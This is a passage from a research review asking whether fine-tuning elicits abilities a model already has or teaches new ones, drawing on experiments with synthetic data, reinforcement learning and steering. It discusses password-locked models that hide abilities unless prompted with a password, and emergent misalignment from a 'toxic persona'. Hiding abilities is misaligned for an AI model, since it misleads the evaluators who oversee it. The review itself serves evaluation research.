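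This makes it less likely that the misalignment comes mainly from stories about evil AIs. It could still come from a more general villain persona learned in pretraining. The toxic persona feature responds to morally questionable characters, and most of them would remain in the pretraining text after discussion of AI was removed. Removing every villain would be impractical and would probably damage the model's understanding of harm.

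Researchers could instead add to the pretraining text an invented character with unrelated traits, such as giving bad medical advice, loving out-of-tune recorders and believing that the year is 1850. They could then fine-tune the model only on the bad medical advice, and do the same with a copy pretrained without the character. If only the first model also began to praise out-of-tune recorders and date its letters 1850, fine-tuning would have brought out a stored character. If both models only became more harmful, the easier-solution account would be the better explanation.

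## What do models with a known training history show?

To check the tests described so far, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They use known-history models, whose training they control so that they know what each model could and could not have learned before fine-tuning.

One way to build such a model is to control its pretraining, usually by training a small network from scratch on invented data. The researchers then know which facts and skills were absent as well as which were present, so they can detect when a test misclassifies teaching as elicitation or the reverse. The other way is to train an ordinary pretrained model to hide an ability it has. This method works with realistic skills, but the ability is always present, so even a useless test that classified every gain as elicitation would get every case right.

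### How many examples restore a hidden ability?

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without using the password. Because the models already had the ability, the number of demonstrations needed to restore it is the number of labelled examples fine-tuning needs when it only brings out an ability.

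On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred. An evaluator who assumed that any gain requiring more than 100 demonstrations was taught would have mistaken the recovered MMLU performance for new learning.

Counting bits instead of labels removes much of this difference. A model that starts by guessing can get at most two bits from each four-option label, or 600 bits from 300 labels. A single 600-token written solution provides about as much, at roughly one bit per token. Greenblatt and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a full response is more informative than an answer letter and harder to memorise.

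These counts may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. Most of the models had learned to hide the ability in a recent round of fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning might undo that more easily than it would undo whatever stops an ordinary model from showing what it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results when they locked models from the start of training, which is some reassurance.

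### Stored but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person and pretrained small models from scratch on nothing else. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. Because one person's details could not be inferred from another's, correct answers about the second half would have to come from pretraining.

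With one biography per person, the fine-tuned model answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the person's name. Neither a model five times larger nor any of the fine-tuning settings they tried solved the problem. Changing the pretraining text did:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people (%) |
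|---|---|
| One, with sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In models trained on one biography per person, a probe that read the activations just after the name identified the employer only about 2% of the time. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at the word just before the employer. The model had apparently linked Meta to the combination of a person's birthday, university and degree, but not to the person's name. A question that gives only the name leaves out the details the model needs to recall the employer. In models trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, a probe could identify all six details almost perfectly just after the name.

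This result supports probing, as long as evaluators probe in the right place. Probing the activations after the name predicted whether fine-tuning could bring a fact out, while probing them later in the biography showed that the model had stored it. The result also shows that failed fine-tuning doesn't prove a fact is absent, since fine-tuning failed to bring out facts that the model could recite word for word.

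Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model facts that it already stores in a less usable form. The fully fine-tuned model answered questions nearly perfectly about the people whose answers were in the fine-tuning data. It probably memorised those answers again from the labels, because training on them barely improved its answers about anyone else. The training history alone would seem to point to elicitation, since pretraining had already supplied the facts.

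The model got much better at answering questions from the same biographies when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining. It then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. What a model learns alongside a fact therefore affects whether it can use that fact later.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

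Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of learning. They started with Pythia-410M, a small open model that had only been pretrained, and trained two copies on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including statements, questions and dialogue. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

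| Request for one of the new capitals | Copy that had seen only statements (%) | Copy that had seen five forms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Each copy's training on the fictional facts included only one of these forms, the plain statement in the first row. Both copies learned the new capitals equally well, so the differences must come from what they learned earlier. The statement-only copy still scored zero on the third request after four times as much training on the new capitals.

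The earlier training helped even when its facts were false. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in it with the wrong capital, the model still averaged 68.1% on the second and third requests, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone. When the earlier training covered currencies instead of capitals, the score was 94.4%. The models had learned how to answer a kind of request and could apply that to facts they were trained on later.

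An evaluator could easily mistake the statement-only copy's failure for ignorance. Evaluators usually check for format problems by scoring the model's most probable answer instead of the one it writes, but that would not have helped here. When Jang and colleagues ranked 2,000 capitals by probability at the end of training, the correct capital almost never came first on the "- Capital of X:" request.

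Interventions on the activations did better. Copying the activations just before the answer from "The capital of X is" into a run on "- Capital of X:" raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Adding a single vector to every request raised it to 92.1%. Jang and colleagues built this vector from the difference between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon, using the word "value" in place of "capital". This is good support for using a single averaged vector to test for elicitation, because the researchers knew that the facts were present.

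A vector could recover these facts even though extensive fine-tuning couldn't recover the biographies. This is likely because each capital came almost directly after its country, so the model linked the two. Birth dates came similarly soon after the person's name in the biographies, and fine-tuning recovered them better than any other detail.

### A thin layer over an intact ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) controlled what a model could do more tightly. For some models they used Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into a network's weights, so they knew exactly what the network computed. They trained others from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar.

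In their main experiment, they first trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

Models trained to count b's in only 0.1% of the counting examples used this shortcut, and did well only on test strings where it worked. In models that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the model worse at its new task. Probes could still read the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper" around the original ability.

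This supports the idea that a small internal change builds on something the model already had. But the existing ability was counting a's, while the score that rose was for counting b's. The model could hardly count b's before fine-tuning and still couldn't afterwards, so an evaluator who concluded from the higher score and small change that fine-tuning had elicited this skill would be wrong. Only test strings on which the shortcut fails would reveal the mistake.

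Fine-tuning sometimes taught the new skill. When the learning rate was higher and the shortcut failed on some training strings, even models with very little earlier training on b learned to count it properly. The thin wrapper is therefore partly a result of a lower learning rate and an easy shortcut, and fine-tuning in general may change a model much more.

Jain and colleagues also measured how quickly a model recovered its old skill when they trained it on that skill again. Models with plenty of earlier practice counting b's relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting only b's took about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's and needed a higher learning rate. Both groups that had once counted a's therefore learned faster than the model that never had, but an evaluator who didn't know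 the models' histories could easily miss the difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps.

They repeated this test with small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining stories had contained no twists. With one of the fine-tuning methods, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories:

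| Steps of training to write twists | Model that had learned twists in pretraining (%) | Model that had not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 |

The first model was ahead early on, as expected if the ability had survived. However, nearly all of Jain and colleagues' percentages for this test are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The gap after 30 steps would then be nine stories against five. Their loss measurements are stronger evidence, because the models that had learned twists in pretraining quickly reached a loss that the controls never reached.

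### Where reinforcement learning adds something

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used models with known training histories to study the dispute over whether base models catch up with fine-tuned ones given enough attempts. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems requiring two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer were right.

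On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems it could raise pass@128 too, by up to 42 points. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, gave the most reliable gains. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only if pretraining left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do.

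On the shorter problems, the pass@k results agree with the training history. The base model had already been trained extensively on such problems, and fine-tuning only made it solve them more often. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining covers standard maths and coding benchmarks similarly well, which would explain why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities on those benchmarks.

The longer problems are harder to classify, because every operation in them was familiar and only the length was new. Suppose a model gets each step right 70% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. On an eight-step problem, pass@1 would rise from 6% to 43%, while pass@128 would stay at about 100%. On a 20-step problem, pass@128 would rise from about 10% to nearly 100%. Doing old steps more reliably could produce much the same pattern as learning something new. Better reliability probably isn't the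 whole explanation, because training on short problems should then have helped with long ones too, and Zhang and colleagues say that real gains required training on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

Another experiment varied how much a model had seen of a particular setting. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The arithmetic was the same in both settings, so a model that can already solve a problem about zoos may be unable to solve the same problem about schools.

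Zhang and colleagues describe 1% as sparse exposure. If they measured the share in tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, or one per model parameter. On the harder problems, the models with enough exposure also produced more solutions structured differently from those in the familiar setting, which is some evidence that they did more than copy old solutions and change the nouns.

### Combining skills the model already has

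A model may know every part of a task without being able to put the parts together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first made sure a model had learned individual string functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. For instance, if f reverses a string and g repeats its first letter, f turns "abc" into "cba" and g turns that into "ccba".

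After reinforcement learning on chains of only two functions, the model could handle combinations it had never seen, including longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate parts. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining old ones.

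Their experiment controls the model's prior knowledge of the functions better than its prior knowledge of how to combine them. Pretraining data for large language models usually includes code with nested function calls. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to combine functions, or it may have brought out a general ability to work through nested calls, which the model then applied to the new functions. The transfer to another task fits both explanations. Repeating the experiment with a model pretrained on text without nested operations would help distinguish them.

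Learning separate skills is not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more readily than practice on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks.

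Rewards alone may not provide that practice if the model never succeeds. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning, without supervised training first, stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combined examples brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% with half as many tokens as the direct run. Most of the improvement came during supervised training, so crediting reinforcement learning with the whole 50% would be badly wrong.

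A longer answer can also be mistaken for a new combination of skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tried to tell the two apart using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems whose solutions had tree shapes absent from training, which suggests that they reused the smaller calculations rather than just writing more steps.

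Combining known parts is different from finding a new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems written in invented symbols. Half of the problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and half gave the result and asked for the starting number. SFT taught some copies to work forwards through the operations, some to work backwards, and some to do either at random. All then had reinforcement learning on longer problems:

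| Method taught by SFT | Short problems, before reinforcement learning (%) | Longer problems, after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | about 80 | about 60 |
| Backwards | about 80 | about 50 |
| Either, at random | about 80 | at least 95 |

The copies that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem, while the others never discovered the method they lacked. These are real models with the same starting score but very different abilities, like those with the three histories in the plural test. Repeated sampling would probably have distinguished them, since a copy that knows both methods and picks one at random will soon try the right one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved a method the model already had, but only when the problems were harder than those in SFT, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

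*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in models that write programs to simulate moving objects. Reinforcement learning raised their success rate on unseen combinations of familiar features, such as a moving box with gravity, from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The rate stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. All of these runs used far less computing power than large developers use, so models might still discover new methods with much longer training.

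### Do small models tell us about large ones?

Models with a known training history are better for showing that a test is unreliable than for showing that it works. If fine-tuning can fail to bring out facts that a small model has stored, evaluators have no good reason to treat the same failure in a large model as proof that it lacks the facts. But a probe that correctly detects what a model learned from invented biographies could still give misleading results for a model trained on billions of web pages.

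Some evidence suggests that these findings carry over to larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li cite later work that confirmed their results in a pretrained Llama model with seven billion parameters. Zucchet and colleagues, who used the same kind of biographies, cite evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do. Training models to combine skills also seems to work at a larger scale. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with four to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked problems, then tested them on chains of three. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But nobody knows in detail what data these models were pretrained on, so the result shows that such training works, but not whether it taught the skill or elicited it.

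Other effects get weaker as pretraining gets broader. After the same statement-only training that left Pythia-410M at 0% on "- Capital of X:", Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved 60.3% of the capitals with that prompt. It had probably seen many more lists of this kind. Jang and colleagues expect model size, pretraining data and instruction tuning to affect how much the form of a request matters.

Large models also see well-known facts in many wordings, so the near-total failure with single biographies should be rare for those facts. Such a failure is more plausible for an obscure technical detail that appears in only one document, and a safety evaluator may be looking for that kind of detail. Even then, the rest of its training may help the model. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some of their invented people several varied biographies, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with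 only one.

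## When do the tests disagree about the same result?

Most researchers apply only one or two tests to a gain from fine-tuning, so when tests disagree, the results usually come from papers that used different models and data. Two studies from 2026 are more useful because each applied several tests to gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning.

### Steering towards the trained model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the features of the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the base model and every later checkpoint, so each feature stands for the same direction throughout and doesn't have to be matched between separate dictionaries.

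The internal change was small and came late in the network. The largest change in any feature's average activity was 0.060 in layer 27 of 28, compared with 0.013 in layer 6. The features that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. But Du and colleagues measured these changes at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, so they could have missed changes in how it works through a solution.

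They then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations. The reward had required a correct answer inside a tag or box, so they scored correctness with and without that requirement:

| Model | Correct and in the required wrapper (%) | Correct in any form (%) | Uses the wrapper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Base model with the features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
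| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but on the strict score it recovered all of it. Most of the strict-score gain came from format, since the score would still have reached about 14.7% if training had changed only how often the model used the wrapper. The scores and their margins of error are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would mean that the number of correct answers in any format rose by about four.

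Du and colleagues looked for features that matter for arithmetic, partly by finding those active in the base model's rare correct solutions. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a fixed level in the base model added only six points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning in the same setting.

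The base model already had these features, but Du and colleagues found that they faded as it wrote, while the trained model kept them active. A constant push may fail because it imitates this poorly, so its failure isn't necessarily a sign of teaching. The result shows that the trained model depends on these features, but not that training created the ability to use them.

For the sampling test, Du and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had no instruction tuning. They took 29 GSM8K problems that this model got wrong when it gave its most probable answer but solved after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and it was right in 23.5% of single attempts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning brought out an ability that model already had, but it can't explain the gains in the other model.

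Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, gave yet another result, and it varied by benchmark. On GSM8K, it raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0%, so prompting recovered 97% of that gain. On the harder MATH-500, prompting raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, which was 36% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which reached 61.4%.

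Longer training also seems to have added something beyond format. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the share of answers that were correct in any format was 40.8%, up from 30.0%. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They say the extra steps started from a checkpoint where progress had levelled off, but the 30.0% seems to be the score of the untrained model, which used the wrapper only 10.8% of the time. The first 600 steps ended at 30.8%, so most of the rise probably came from the extra steps. On 120 problems, the full rise would mean 13 more correct answers, and two independent tests of the same model would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. The sampling test used another model, so it doesn't show whether this base model could already have solved those 13.

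### Replacing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained-only model, and a version of it that they trained with GRPO. The training raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to get the same gain by changing how the base model generates text, without changing its weights.

The first method was power sampling, which favours responses that are already probable under the base model. At the setting used, a response twice as probable as another is sampled 16 times as often. On MATH-500, this recovered 17.7% of the gap. On AIME, it didn't consistently improve results, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

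Next, they ran both models together, using the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. The trained model's responses nearly always begin with "Alright", so they also tested the effect of that word alone, and whether fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" would help.

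| Change to the base model | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | Gap recovered at pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Power sampling only where the trained model probably differs | 9.8 | 24.2 | none |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35 |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's own top choice where the models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51 |
| Use the trained model's top choice where the models differ | 18.4 | 43.3 | 91 |
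| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100 |

The model can't have learned mathematics from a single word that contains none, so a third of the gain looks like elicitation. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, and neither the base model's top choices nor fixed rules reproduced most of that increase.

One problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The base model could find the two families of solutions, but it failed all 16 attempts because it never checked whether the families overlap. In one run that combined the base model with the trained model, the count had reached 118 when the trained model supplied the word "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check, found the pair that belonged to both families, and corrected the answer to 117.

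The base model could evidently carry out the check once something prompted it. But 4% of the tokens is still about 250 choices per response, and these depend on the problem. The 100 most frequent replacements made up only 17% of the total, so a short list of habits can't account for them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty predicts very well where the trained model's probabilities will differ most from its own. That uncertainty doesn't determine which token to use there, and reinforcement learning supplied that choice.

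Repeated sampling seems to contradict this. In a separate, larger run, the trained model solved 39.4% of the problems with 16 attempts at each, and the base model solved 31.0%. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The combination of the two models solved 67.5%, clearly more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses.

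The results fit together if training taught the model which of its possible continuations to prefer. The failure of power sampling is consistent with this, because power sampling amplifies the base model's existing preferences, including wrong ones. If a wrong response is three times as probable as the right one, power sampling makes it 81 times as frequent as the right one. In the formula that Li and Liu derive for reinforcement learning, only the correct response gains weight, however rare it was. Rewards supply information about which responses are correct that the base model's probabilities alone do not contain. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish that training created new ways of reasoning.

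### Verdicts on five kinds of result

The table compares five tests on results from this and earlier sections. "Measured" means a study ran the test or something close to it, and the verdict is the usual interpretation of the outcome, even when that interpretation is wrong. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from related evidence.

| Result | Labels | Parameters | Sampling | Probe | Internal change |
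|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | Elicitation (measured) | Elicitation (measured) | Elicitation (measured) | Unclear (inferred) | Mostly elicitation (measured) |
| One inserted false fact | Teaching (measured) | Elicitation (measured) | Elicitation if the answer is easy to guess (inferred) | Teaching (inferred) | Elicitation (measured) |
| A fact stored but not retrievable | Teaching (measured) | Elicitation (inferred) | Teaching (inferred) | Depends on where it reads (measured) | Elicitation (measured) |
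| Composition of known skills | Teaching (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Depends on the base model (measured) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Emergent misalignment | Elicitation (measured) | Elicitation (measured) | Depends on the prompt (measured) | Elicitation (inferred) | Elicitation (measured) |

The tests agree most on school mathematics. The probe gives the weakest evidence there because it can miss answers that the model works out in writing.

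Training a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome counts as teaching, since a model can't have known something false. Yet two other tests suggest elicitation, because a rank-one edit is enough to insert the claim and a base model that names random cities will eventually place the tower in Rome. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-one LoRA could reliably implant a false belief, but it needed ten passes through 40,000 documents. The small number of parameters suggests elicitation, while the amount of training suggests teaching.

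The stored fact has the opposite problem, because the model did learn it earlier. When Jang and colleagues asked for the new capitals in list form, extra training on plain statements didn't help, as if the model had never learned them. But changing the end of the request from a colon to "is" raised accuracy from zero to 94.8%. Adding a single vector also restored the facts, so a very small trained update probably would too. The probe result comes from the invented biographies, where the probe failed just after a person's name and succeeded later in the text.

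Most of the entries for composition are blank. A probe might find each skill separately without showing whether the model can combine them, and a rule for combining skills might need very few parameters whether the model already had it or learned it during fine-tuning.

For emergent misalignment, the label verdict is based on an experiment in which eight harmful answers in the prompt made models more harmful. The original training used 6,000 insecure programs, which is too many to suggest elicitation. The probe verdict is inferred from the "toxic persona" feature, which researchers found with a sparse autoencoder rather than a trained classifier.

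### Tests that measure different things

Several of these conflicts disappear when we read each result as a claim only about what that test measures. Tests based on labels and parameters are about how much information training added, sampling is about what the model can produce, and probing is about what someone can decode from its activations. Measures of internal change describe how much of the network changed.

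The false fact about the Eiffel Tower adds only about ten bits, so the EDL that Donoway and colleagues propose and the necessary update would both be tiny. Both results are correct, but fine-tuning still taught the model something, because the model lacked those ten bits, so a small EDL or a small update doesn't rule out teaching.

Parameter counts are more useful when there are many facts to store. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on between 512 and 28,672 artificial facts, and higher LoRA ranks could hold more facts before errors rose sharply. An update that is far too small to store 28,672 facts can easily store one, so a low rank can be strong evidence that fine-tuning didn't teach a large body of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning taught a single fact.

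*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it, which resolves much of the conflict over the stored fact. By the paper's definitions, a model encodes a fact if it can complete the statement in the text that contained it, and knows the fact if it can answer questions about it in a range of equivalent contexts. The model that failed on list items encoded the new capitals without knowing them. Training that fixes this adds a way to retrieve a fact the model had already stored.

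Probes and sampling disagree in a similar way. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model could sometimes recognise an answer it never produced, so both results can be correct.

### Different base models and training methods

Two evaluators can also disagree because they use the same test with different settings. Li and Liu point out that what counts as reachable depends on the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget. In the AIME experiment, the verdict was different at 16 attempts than at 256. In Du and colleagues' work, it depended on whether a correct answer without a wrapper counted.

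*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied reinforcement learning with identical data to two base models. One had learned separately to recall facts from memory and to use facts in its prompt, while the other had trained on tasks that combined the two. After reinforcement learning, the first model still outperformed its base version when both were given 512 attempts. The second model's base version had caught up by 32 attempts. Testing only one of these models would have led to a confident conclusion about reinforcement learning, when the result depended on the base model.

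Changing the training method can also reverse a verdict based on how many parameters or examples the training needs. When Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, SFT fell well short of reinforcement learning, so an evaluator who tried only SFT might conclude that the model lacked part of the ability. The number of examples used to teach new facts varies just as widely. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses 24 varied examples of each fact, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents. The smallest number that has worked with any method is therefore more informative than the number that one method needs.

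### Conflicts that remain

Composition is the clearest case of a disagreement that more precise wording doesn't settle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained models on separate arithmetic skills, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought large improvements if the earlier SFT had included two-part problems, but none if it hadn't, even though the model had every separate skill. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the string-function experiments of Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills.

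The length of the chains may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two functions, which a model might occasionally get right by chance or from earlier training. Accidental successes are far rarer with chains of three to five parts, so reinforcement learning has less to reward. Running reinforcement learning on two-part problems first, with no combined examples in SFT, would test this. If the training still failed, the models' pretraining would be a more likely explanation, since one model's data may have included far more nested operations than the other's.

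The cause of the gain from Du and colleagues' longer training is also unresolved. Format can't explain it, because the score ignored format, but either better reliability or a new ability could. Sampling the same base model several hundred times on the newly solved problems and checking its reasoning would help distinguish these two explanations.

Specifying the prompt resolves the conflict over sampling in emergent misalignment, since the original models gave harmful answers when told to be evil but not when asked ordinary questions. None of the tests in the table shows whether fine-tuning created the tendency to give harmful answers or brought out one that already existed.

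## Is the distinction well defined?

Better experiments may not resolve every conflict between the tests' results, because researchers don't agree on what it means for a model to already have an ability. There are also good reasons to doubt that a sharp line separates eliciting an ability from teaching it.

### Why a sharp line is hard to draw

A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so the base model "could already produce" any answer. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the problem with UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks each token at random. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real model produces, yet it would have almost no capabilities.

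Almost any new skill is also a combination of old ones. A proof consists of steps, the steps consist of words, and the base model can already write every word. We might therefore say that the model lacked the skill if we describe it as "proving this theorem", but that it had everything it needed if we list the steps.

The length of the program needed to adapt a model also rises gradually. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled way to decide whether, for example, a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% accuracy should count as superficial.

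Evaluators also have some choice about which checkpoint to treat as the base model. If they choose one from halfway through fine-tuning, the second half of the run may look like elicitation, because the teaching happened in the first half.

### A model that knows two operations

Suppose, along the lines of experiments by Yuan and colleagues, that a base model can reverse a string and can repeat its first letter, each with 90% accuracy. When asked to do both in that order in a single request, it gives the right answer ("ccba" for "abc") once in 1,000 attempts. Developers then fine-tune it on such requests, and its accuracy on them rises to 80%.

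Mistakes in the separate operations can't explain the low starting score, since two operations at 90% each should both succeed 81% of the time. But the model could clearly do each operation, so it isn't obvious whether the developers taught it to chain them or brought out an ability it already had.

### Accessible support

Li and Liu would ask whether the right answers were already in the model's accessible support, the behaviours it can practically produce within stated budgets. Fine-tuning elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within that support more likely, and creates one if it changes the support itself. They distinguish four regimes, from clear elicitation to clear creation:

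- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the model already behaves this way under ordinary sampling, and training makes the behaviour more stable. Much instruction following belongs here.
- Tail reweighting: the behaviour is rare in single attempts but appears among many, and training makes it common.
- Barrier-crossing discovery: success requires a series of unlikely steps, so training needs help from search, tools or rewards for single steps.
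- Unsupported: the base model gives the behaviour no probability, so there is nothing to reward, and someone has to supply new information or a better model.

Tail reweighting is easy to mistake for creation. If reinforcement learning beats SFT on ordinary examples, this may be because an automatic checker picked out rare successes that those examples lacked. Li and Liu think it is fairer to compare reinforcement learning with SFT on answers that a checker has selected.

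The two-operation model doesn't fit neatly into one regime. With a target of 80%, the verdict depends on what the evaluator lets the base model do:

| What the base model gets | Problems it solves (%) | Verdict on the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1 | Creation |
| Ten attempts and a checker | 1 | Creation |
| 10,000 attempts and a checker | nearly 100 | Elicitation |
| A script that runs it once for each operation | 81 | Elicitation |

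The third row looks like tail reweighting, because the complete answer appears with enough sampling. The fourth suggests a barrier, because saving the intermediate string solves the problem. Li and Liu accept this kind of dependence. They offer accessible support as a way to diagnose where a gain came from, not as "a new formal object with a unique estimator".

One natural place to draw the line is where the base model's probability reaches zero, because the formula for exponential reweighting breaks down there. But a softmax never reaches zero under unrestricted sampling, and nothing changes suddenly as the probability approaches it, so in practice the line has to depend on the budget. For an answer of probability p to overtake one that the model gives nearly every time, its reward must be higher by about β × ln(1/p), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.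 That is about 14β for a probability of one in a million and 138β for one in 10⁶⁰.

### Putting numbers on the budget

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, set explicit thresholds. They treat a problem as beyond a model if its chance of success per attempt is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate statistically compatible with no successes in 128 attempts. They treat it as within the model's ability if the chance is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. They call anything in between transitional, which is a sensible way to handle unclear cases.

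They then used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations, such as adding the positions of three lettered rotors, in four invented puzzle systems. The test problems required chains of two to five operations. Among the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% crossed the upper threshold afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60%, which is too large a change to be luck.

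Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the single steps became more reliable. Raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing five steps in a row from 0.24% to 17%. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates the ability to solve whole problems by amplifying single steps.

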